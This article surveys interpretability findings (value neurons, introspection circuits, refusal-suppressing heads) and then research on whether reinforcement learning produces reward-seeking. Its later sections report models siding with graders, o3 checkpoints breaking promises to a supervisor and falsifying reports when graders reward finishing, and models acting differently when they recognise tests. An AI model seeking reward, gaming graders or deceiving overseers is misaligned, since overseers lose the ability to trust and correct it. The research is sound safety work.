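*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, February 2026) describes two sets of neurons, a term it uses for channels of the residual stream. Value neurons predict how likely the model is to end up with a correct answer, and dopamine neurons track sudden changes in that likelihood. Dopamine neurons are named after the brain cells that release dopamine and signal the difference between expected and actual reward. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in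 Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported related signals in Llama 3 70B when it learned tasks from examples in its prompt.

To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe on one layer at a time. Let $V(s_t)$ be the probe's prediction after the model has written $t$ tokens of an answer of length $T$, and let $r$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises the sum of the squares of

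$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_{T+1} = r - V(s_T)$$

where $\gamma$ is just below 1. Each prediction has to agree with the next one, and the last has to agree with the result. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. Xu and colleagues then ranked the channels by the total size of the probe's weights on them and dropped the lowest-ranked ones.

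They tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured the AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly scores higher than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed about the same when they kept only 1% of the channels, but they don't report the AUC for a random 1%.

The prediction is modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all channels and 0.62 for question length alone. The 0.67 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best pruning level in each case. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both sets. At the end of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

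For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete it several times from each paragraph break. They used the share of correct completions to estimate the value at that break, then trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one break to the next, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged only 0.28 across layers in a seven-billion-parameter model.

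The signal is still useful. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. With a probe trained on a different set of problems, the model solved 94.4% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.7% with random choices among the candidates. An outside program uses the signal in this setup, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself uses it.

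### What happens when researchers zero the value neurons

In their removal tests, Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the channels in one layer of a Qwen2.5 7B model trained for reasoning. The model normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, and the table shows its accuracy with those channels zeroed.

| Channels zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
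| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on something in the value neurons, but it may not be a prediction of success. One per cent of this model's channels is about 36, and zeroing a single massive activation or outlier feature among them could explain the loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked for this by zeroing massive activations separately, which left accuracy at 76.0%, but they ran that control only in layer 2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B appear in layers 4 and 5, so there was probably little to remove in layer 2. Zeroing the value neurons did the most harm in layer 5, where the massive activations should be complete.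 Repeating the control there would be easy and informative.

Zeroing outlier channels in layer 2 lowered accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than the one to 37.0%. So outlier features alone probably don't explain the result in that layer.

Xu and colleagues also report that the damage is specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons of layer 2 lowered scores by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on GSM8K and 16 on the science questions of ARC, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. These results fit a role in reasoning, but differences in answer length could also explain them. If the change spoils 0.2% of tokens, a 5-token answer has a 99% chance of containing no spoiled tokens, while a 500-token solution has only a 37% chance. A task with long answers and no reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would distinguish these explanations.

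In another experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model, zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in early layers stopped a dopamine neuron in layer 5 from tracking the model's progress. Zeroing a random 20% had little effect on that neuron. Since zeroing 1% can be enough to ruin the smaller model's answers, zeroing the top 20% may simply have broken the larger one.

Much of the value-neuron pattern seems to arise in ordinary pretraining, without reward training. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of channels in Qwen2.5 7B with the top 1% in each of two versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. About 44% of the channels in the original's set were also in each version's set. The overlap (shared channels divided by all channels in either set) was 0.28 to 0.29, against 0.005 by chance.

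Probes on small sets of channels also worked in Llama, Phi and other Qwen models, but the channels themselves match only between models that share an ancestor. Outlier features would give the same result, because a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's large channels. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and say that overlap with large activations may confound it. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

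A more direct way to test whether a model uses the prediction would be to change the predicted value without deleting anything. If raising the value made the model stop checking its work, or lowering it made the model start checking again, the model would be using the prediction. They list this test as a next step.

### Reporting an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested a different undesigned ability in this more direct way, by adding concept vectors to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asking the models about them. To make a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. After telling the model about the procedure, Lindsey added the vector to its residual stream while asking whether it detected an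 injected thought.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model could otherwise read its own output and infer the injection from it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported an injection, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%.

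Most trials failed. With "ocean" injected, the model once responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had reached the output even though the model denied detecting it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

An injection might simply push a model towards answering "yes". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 didn't say "yes" more often. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), other researchers found that injection did push Mistral 22B towards "yes", so the Opus 4.1 result doesn't extend to every model.

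### The circuit behind the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, published in March 2026, traces the ability in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Across 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, and it never reported one when nothing was injected. This rate isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20% because it includes reports that don't name the concept.

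The paper also gives better evidence against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". If detection depended on how far a vector points in one direction, a vector and its opposite could never both trigger it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. Both injections triggered detection in 23% of pairs.

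To find the circuit, they used transcoders, which rewrite the output of a feed-forward block as a sum of many separate features. Two groups of features turned out to matter:

- Gates, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
- Evidence carriers, most common just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to only some kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates.

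The model denies an injection by default, but a large enough disturbance turns the denial off. Resetting the main gates to their usual values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials, although there was none. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. These interventions show that the gates help produce the report, which a probe could not have shown.

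The circuit is concentrated only at the gates. The researchers picked out 200 candidate gates, but there are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the top-ranked carriers had little effect. No single attention head mattered either. Naming the concept relies largely on other parts of the network. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim of detection, resetting the gates lowered its success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

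Many of the gates also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a negative answer, so they may be part of a general mechanism for saying "no" that injections happen to disturb. The paper doesn't test what else a model would lose without them.

### Preference training and introspection

Base models, which have had only pretraining, can't tell injected trials from normal ones. Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, which makes it possible to test when the ability appears. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, didn't produce it. It appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

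They then trained their own versions. In the table, a positive number means that the model reported injections more often when there was one.

| Training of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised model | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO model | +9.8 |
| Supervised model, more training on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised model, then DPO | +14.4 |
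| Base model, then DPO | +8.4 |
| Supervised model, then DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Supervised model, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The circuit seems to form when training compares better and worse answers, whatever their subject, since leaving out any one type of training data made little difference. In Gemma, too, the gates' characteristic response was much weaker in the base model. Preference training apparently built much of the circuit as a by-product, though the paper doesn't explain how.

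Refusal training seems to suppress some of these reports. Counteracting it in Gemma raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single constant vector and adding it to one layer raised detection of concepts outside the training set by 75 percentage points without any false alarms.

The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no sign of the ability in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and tentatively concludes that it comes from Anthropic's own training at the scale of its best models. The results from Gemma and OLMo show that this explanation is too narrow. But when the model also had to name the concept, the developers' DPO version of OLMo succeeded only 3.5% of the time, so a different model could easily show nothing. Meta also used DPO for Llama 3.1, which suggests that preference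 training isn't always enough to produce the ability.

Even simpler training can produce another kind of self-knowledge. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then predict which word it would give, although it had never been trained on questions about itself. This is weak evidence of introspection, because a model that has learned to produce a word after a question may produce that word whenever the question appears, including inside another question.

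If a model can reliably report concepts injected into its activations, its reports could help researchers audit it. But researchers also alter activations to test models, and a model that can detect this might behave differently during the test. There is little evidence for either possibility yet, because all these results come from a very artificial setting.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Unlike the other cases, refusal is a behaviour that developers deliberately train for, but the optimiser determines its internal form.

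In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. They trained a linear probe to estimate from the residual stream whether a model was about to refuse. In models with poor safety records, the estimate rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

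The probe's training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than upcoming refusals. Its high readings therefore may not mean that the model was about to refuse. If the probe does detect harmful subjects, the models recognise the harm throughout, and the cliff is the point where that recognition stops affecting the answer.

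At the cliff, only attention can bring in information from the earlier reasoning, so Yin and colleagues looked at individual heads. They took what each head adds to the residual stream at that point, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, and scored it with the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$:

$$s = \mathbf{w}^\top \Delta\mathbf{h} + b$$

Most heads contributed little. A few, mainly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal.

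Disabling 3% of these heads cut the share of harmful outputs below 10%. Beforehand, two of the models had produced harmful outputs for 31% to 32% of direct harmful requests. The number of heads disabled is unclear because the paper describes the 3% both as a share of the heads it identified and as the cutoff for identifying them. In a model with 1,024 heads, the cutoff would select about 30, while 3% of an already small group might be only one or two.

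Either way, the test changes what the models write, so it shows that they use these heads, but not what else the heads do. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse and that changing a few may harm other abilities. They also don't establish when the heads arise. Training for reasoning is the obvious candidate, since it rewards correct answers and not refusals, but confirming this would require comparing the same heads before and after that training.

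As a practical repair, they trained the model further instead. They picked the 700 examples in which the refusal score fell most from its peak during reasoning to its final value. Training on these reduced harmful outputs to between 3% and 6% on two test sets and lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at most one point. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced harmful outputs to between 1% and 2.5%.

### Shared and separate refusal signals

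A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and another for that of a real private individual, which it shouldn't give. Each had a near-identical partner that the model could properly answer. The matching keeps the subject the same, which avoids the weakness in Yin and colleagues' probe.

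For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their partners. The two resulting directions were similar. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 across three models and three versions with extra refusal training. They also split each direction into a shared part, of length 0.92 to 0.95, and a separate part, of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths aren't additional evidence, because they follow from the cosine $c$:

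$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{separate} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

In terms of squared length, 85% to 90% of each direction is shared.

The overlap is asymmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety signal contains more of what the two signals share. The prompts may also contribute to the asymmetry. The knowledge refusals involve invented or unsupported things, so a probe can learn to detect unfamiliar names, which doesn't help it classify requests about real people.

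Signals specific to one kind of refusal emerge mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues therefore suggest that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. If so, training a model to admit ignorance may also change how it handles harmful requests. In their experiments, safety training followed by knowledge training badly reduced general ability, while the opposite order preserved it.

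None of these studies includes a replacement test, so they can't show whether a differently built model would need the same mechanisms. The table summarizes the findings so far, with attention sinks for comparison.

| Mechanism | Did anyone train for it? | Is it concentrated in a few parts? | Does the model use it? | Does the rest of the model depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | No | Yes, usually one token | Yes, to switch heads off | Yes, in ordinary trained models |
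| Value neurons | No; largely present before reward training | Unclear; 1% of channels is enough for a probe | Untested | Unclear; removal ruins reasoning, but the channels may hold other things |
| Dopamine neurons | Probably not; untested in base models | Unclear; a small set of channels is enough for a probe | Untested | Untested |
| Detection of inserted concepts | No; a by-product of preference training | Partly; few gates, but very many evidence carriers | Yes, when asked about injections; mostly untested elsewhere | Untested |
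| Refusal-suppressing heads | Probably not; origin untested | Yes, a small share of heads | Yes; disabling them changes the output | Untested, apart from refusal |
| Shared refusal direction | The behaviour, but not its internal form | Partly; one direction, which may span many channels | Yes for safety refusals, according to earlier work that Son and colleagues cite | Partly; refusal training also affects reports of inserted concepts |

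## Whether goals and reward-seeking could arise the same way

A goal is a pattern in what a model does across many situations. Unlike the mechanisms in the previous section, such as value neurons or the introspection circuit, it may have no specific location in the network. Training might still produce unintended goals for the same reasons that it produces attention sinks. The best-studied candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what a grader (the process that scores its answers during training) will reward and acts on that.

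### Four premises

The argument that training could produce a load-bearing structure nobody designed has four premises:

1. A need recurs across most training situations.
2. The model's design includes no part that meets the need.
3. Training can reach a cheap solution that works in nearly all of those situations.
4. Once the solution exists, the rest of the model adapts to it.

The first three make it likely that the solution will form. The fourth makes it load-bearing.

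All four premises hold for attention sinks. Heads often need to switch off, softmax attention gives them no direct way to do so, the first token provides an easy indirect way, and the finished model can fail without it. The second premise matters a great deal, since sinks nearly vanish when each head has its own gate and can switch off directly. Sinks can also form when the fourth premise doesn't hold, as in Barbero and colleagues' small model, which hardly depended on its BOS token.

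Reward-seeking could meet the first three conditions. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Information about what the grader will accept is useful in every task, and the architecture doesn't supply it. But pretraining data includes a great deal of text about tests and examiners, so models may not need to learn much more to reason about graders in general.

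The premises don't determine which solution will form. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seeking support several related motivations about equally well. Attention sinks, likewise, can form in different places.

### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues described an older form of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well, and they call it the base optimiser. Most networks it produces don't optimise for anything themselves, but a network could run an optimisation algorithm of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the problem of making its objective match the intended one is called inner alignment.

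Small transformers can learn to run an optimisation algorithm, as von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose a prompt contains $n$ examples, each an input $\mathbf{x}_i$ with an answer $y_i$, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input $\mathbf{x}_q$. One approach is to fit a rule $y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ by reducing the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i - y_i)^2$. Starting from $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{0}$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $\mathbf{w} = \eta \sum_i y_i \mathbf{x}_i$. The prediction is then

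$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\eta\, y_i)\,(\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_q)$$

An attention head without a softmax produces the same output when $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the query, each $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a key and each $\eta y_i$ is a value. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and $\eta$ is 0.2, the prediction for an input of 3 is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random problems, it learned nearly the same calculation.

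*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng et al., 2024) examines when this happens. It studies one layer of linear attention that learns to predict sequences in which each vector is a fixed matrix times the previous one. The paper proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training leads the layer to estimate the matrix with one step of gradient descent. For more general data, it proves that the layer usually doesn't learn plain gradient descent.

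These models are very far from having goals. Their objective is the prediction error on the examples in the current prompt and involves nothing outside it. The researchers also chose data consisting only of problems that gradient descent can solve. The results support the third premise for optimisation procedures, since ordinary training can produce one, but they don't show what a larger model would optimise for.

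Other experiments show that agents can learn the wrong objective, whether or not they optimise internally. In one case, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 test environments and found that the learned goals varied with the pipeline.

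### Measuring reward-seeking

Good behaviour can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader and those intentions agree. Bad behaviour isn't a reliable sign of reward-seeking either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat-racing agent that spun in circles hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that refrains from faking its test results only because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

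Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the alternative, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described AI models following either preference, so imitation shouldn't explain a difference between the copies.

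An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. Describing opposite preferences prevents this inference. Let $a$ be how often a model uses a certain style when the grader prefers it and another party prefers the alternative, and let $b$ be how often it uses that style when the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

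$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Each term is the log-odds of a rate, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of GPT-OSS 120B that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

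They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. The results changed much less for conflicts among those other three parties. This is good evidence that later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing invented documents, because that should have widened every gap. However, the trend was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

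Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

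| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on the documents, so most of its gap comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty and began to keep its promises. The late checkpoint may already have been acting as if the grader wanted the task finished, or it may have had a habit of finishing tasks that new information about the grader could override. In either case, its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

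Models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards were also more sensitive to the grader. On one coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or be too weak a model, but the replication doesn't establish which. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible result of reinforcement learning, but there is no evidence yet that it is a general one.

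### How a tendency spreads without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ score how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, its average level $T$ changes by

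$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers with the trait, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without it. If 10% of answers have the trait and training multiplies their probability by 1.2, the share rises to 12%. If no answers have it, nothing changes, however useful it would have been. A tendency can therefore spread this way only if the model already shows it occasionally, which makes the third premise more precise.

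Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change.

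Copying a suggestion itself earned reward in this experiment, because a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The word "hitchhiking" wrongly implies that copying only accompanied some other rewarded trait. Reward-seeking would spread in the same way if it helped a model score well. The equation applies equally to useful traits and to traits that merely accompany them, so it can describe a change without explaining why it happened.

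### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A model can also score well by learning each task separately, without any concept of a grader. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when reward-seeking would prevail over this kind of learning. It treats every attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not and tracks three quantities: how much better reward-seeking attempts score at first, how fast each approach improves with practice, and how much learning in one task carries over to others.

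Reward-seeking may not have time to become common during training on a single task. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is reward-seeking, which is a log-odds of −9.2. Reward-seeking attempts score better at first, so training makes them more frequent. But nearly all attempts are ordinary, so the model gets far more practice at those, and they soon score as well. If the log-odds have risen by 2 by then, only about one attempt in 1,300 is reward-seeking.

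Now suppose training divides the same amount of computing among five tasks, and the ordinary skills for each task don't help with the others. Each skill gets a fifth of the practice, so ordinary attempts take five times as long to catch up. If the tendency to think about the grader carries over fully, all five tasks strengthen it throughout that time. If the run is long enough, the total rise is 10 instead of 2, and about 69% of attempts become reward-seeking. These numbers are invented, but the toy model behaves the same way. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

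Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which divides the change in a trait during reinforcement learning into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

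Varied training had the opposite effect on the BOS token, since models learned not to depend on it when some training sequences lacked it. The two results are compatible because variety weakens dependence on a cue that is sometimes missing, whereas every reinforcement learning task has a reward. Adding tasks therefore makes narrower habits less useful but leaves reward-seeking useful.

The prediction depends on what carries over between tasks. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. It also assumes that practice at one approach never improves the other, which the author calls probably unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking, so varied training might mainly strengthen general reasoning. Another reader argued that thinking about the grader takes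 extra computation, so training shouldn't favour it when the task still requires all the ordinary skills.

The post proposes experiments to test these assumptions. Researchers could fine-tune a small model to seek reward occasionally, adjust how much this helps in each task, and train it on one task or several. They could measure how well each approach transfers and check whether a rarer tendency needs more tasks to take over.

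### Where the comparison with sinks breaks down

An attention sink needs to carry almost no information. A vision model recovered its full accuracy when each head had a constant key and value in place of the outliers. Reward-seeking requires a general concept of graders and a way to work out what each one will accept, which a constant couldn't provide. Pretraining may already have supplied much of this, in which case reinforcement learning would only have to make the model use it more often. Reward-seeking would then be easy to learn, though still much more complicated than a sink.

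Sinks also form in almost every model with ordinary softmax attention, while learned goals vary with the data. Brown and Young's results and the failed replication on Olmo both support this. The difference is partly answered by the fact that the form of a sink varies too, and only the need for one is constant. Scoring well is a constant need in reinforcement learning, but models can meet it in many more ways, some of them harmless, such as learning to do the tasks properly. The analogy therefore supports predicting that something will form to meet the need, but not that it will be reward-seeking.

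Sinks are easy to find in an attention map, but a tendency may have no single location. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation by the actions it favours and doesn't assume that it corresponds to a distinct part of the network. A tendency without a single location can still have measurable effects, as the experiments on o3 show, but it is harder to remove cleanly, because deleting one part of the network might leave it intact and deleting many might damage everything else.

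Measuring a tendency such as reward-seeking can also change it, whereas an attention sink forms the same way whether or not anyone measures it. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model recognised that a conflict between users and graders was a test, and chose the users because it expected graders to reward that. This is partly why they used fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

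### Could a designed part remove the need?

For reward-seeking, the equivalent of an attention gate would have to let a model score just as well without thinking about the grader. One possibility is to tell the model exactly how each answer will be graded, so that it has nothing to infer. This would work only if the instructions covered everything that affects the grade, including the grader's mistakes. It might also teach the model to look for grading instructions everywhere.

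A grader that rewarded exactly what the developers wanted would prevent reward-seeking from causing bad behaviour during training. Reward-seeking could still form, because a model that correctly predicts what such a grader will reward scores as highly as one that simply does what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues expect this to make reward-seeking hard to remove, since training can't penalise it when the scores are the same.

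Some proposals aim to make a tendency of this kind less dangerous if it forms. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving models a benign set of reward-seeking traits in advance. If flawed training then encourages reward-hacking, it should strengthen these traits instead of something worse, such as long-term power-seeking. This resembles a register token more than a gate, because the behaviour still occurs, but where it does less harm.

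Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying an unintended preference when that takes few resources, so that the model no longer needs to pursue it by other means. Developers could do this after training, once the preference has formed. What they provide would have to match what the model already relies on, as a constant key and value must in a finished vision model. Nobody knows how to check this match for a preference as easily as one can check a model's accuracy.

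### What would show that reward-seeking is load-bearing

The o3 experiments show that some models' actions depend on what they have learned about the grader. This fits a definition quoted in Betley (2026), *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, which says that a cognitive pattern has influence to the extent that the model's actions would have been different without it. Calling reward-seeking load-bearing is a stronger claim, because it requires that removing reward-seeking would damage abilities that don't involve satisfying a grader.

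The closest thing to a removal test comes from Anthropic. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to hack differently from harder ones. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This shows that the model used the representation, but one would expect a lower reward even if steering only stopped the model from exploiting the grader.

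A better test would use tasks where the model can't exploit the grader, such as proofs that a computer checks completely or ordinary conversations with no sign of grading. If suppressing the representation made the model much worse at these tasks, the model's other abilities would seem to depend on that representation. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how much damage comes from disturbing the activations at all. The result would be more convincing if the damage also grew between early and late checkpoints of one training run, as the fourth premise predicts.

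Even then, the damage might come from a mismatch that a little more training could repair, as it did when researchers disabled BERT's outliers before fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could keep the representation suppressed while training the model on the same tasks. A quick recovery would mean that the abilities don't need reward-seeking, even though the finished model had come to rely on it. If the model recovered only by forming a new representation of the grader, that would suggest that the training still created a need for one.

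Researchers could go further with a replacement test, training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with complete grading instructions and one without, and comparing them using the invented documents. If the copy with instructions performed as well but was much less sensitive to the grader, reward-seeking would be avoidable in the same way as an attention sink. Persistence alone wouldn't show that other parts of the model depend on reward-seeking, since a tendency can also survive because training doesn't penalize it.
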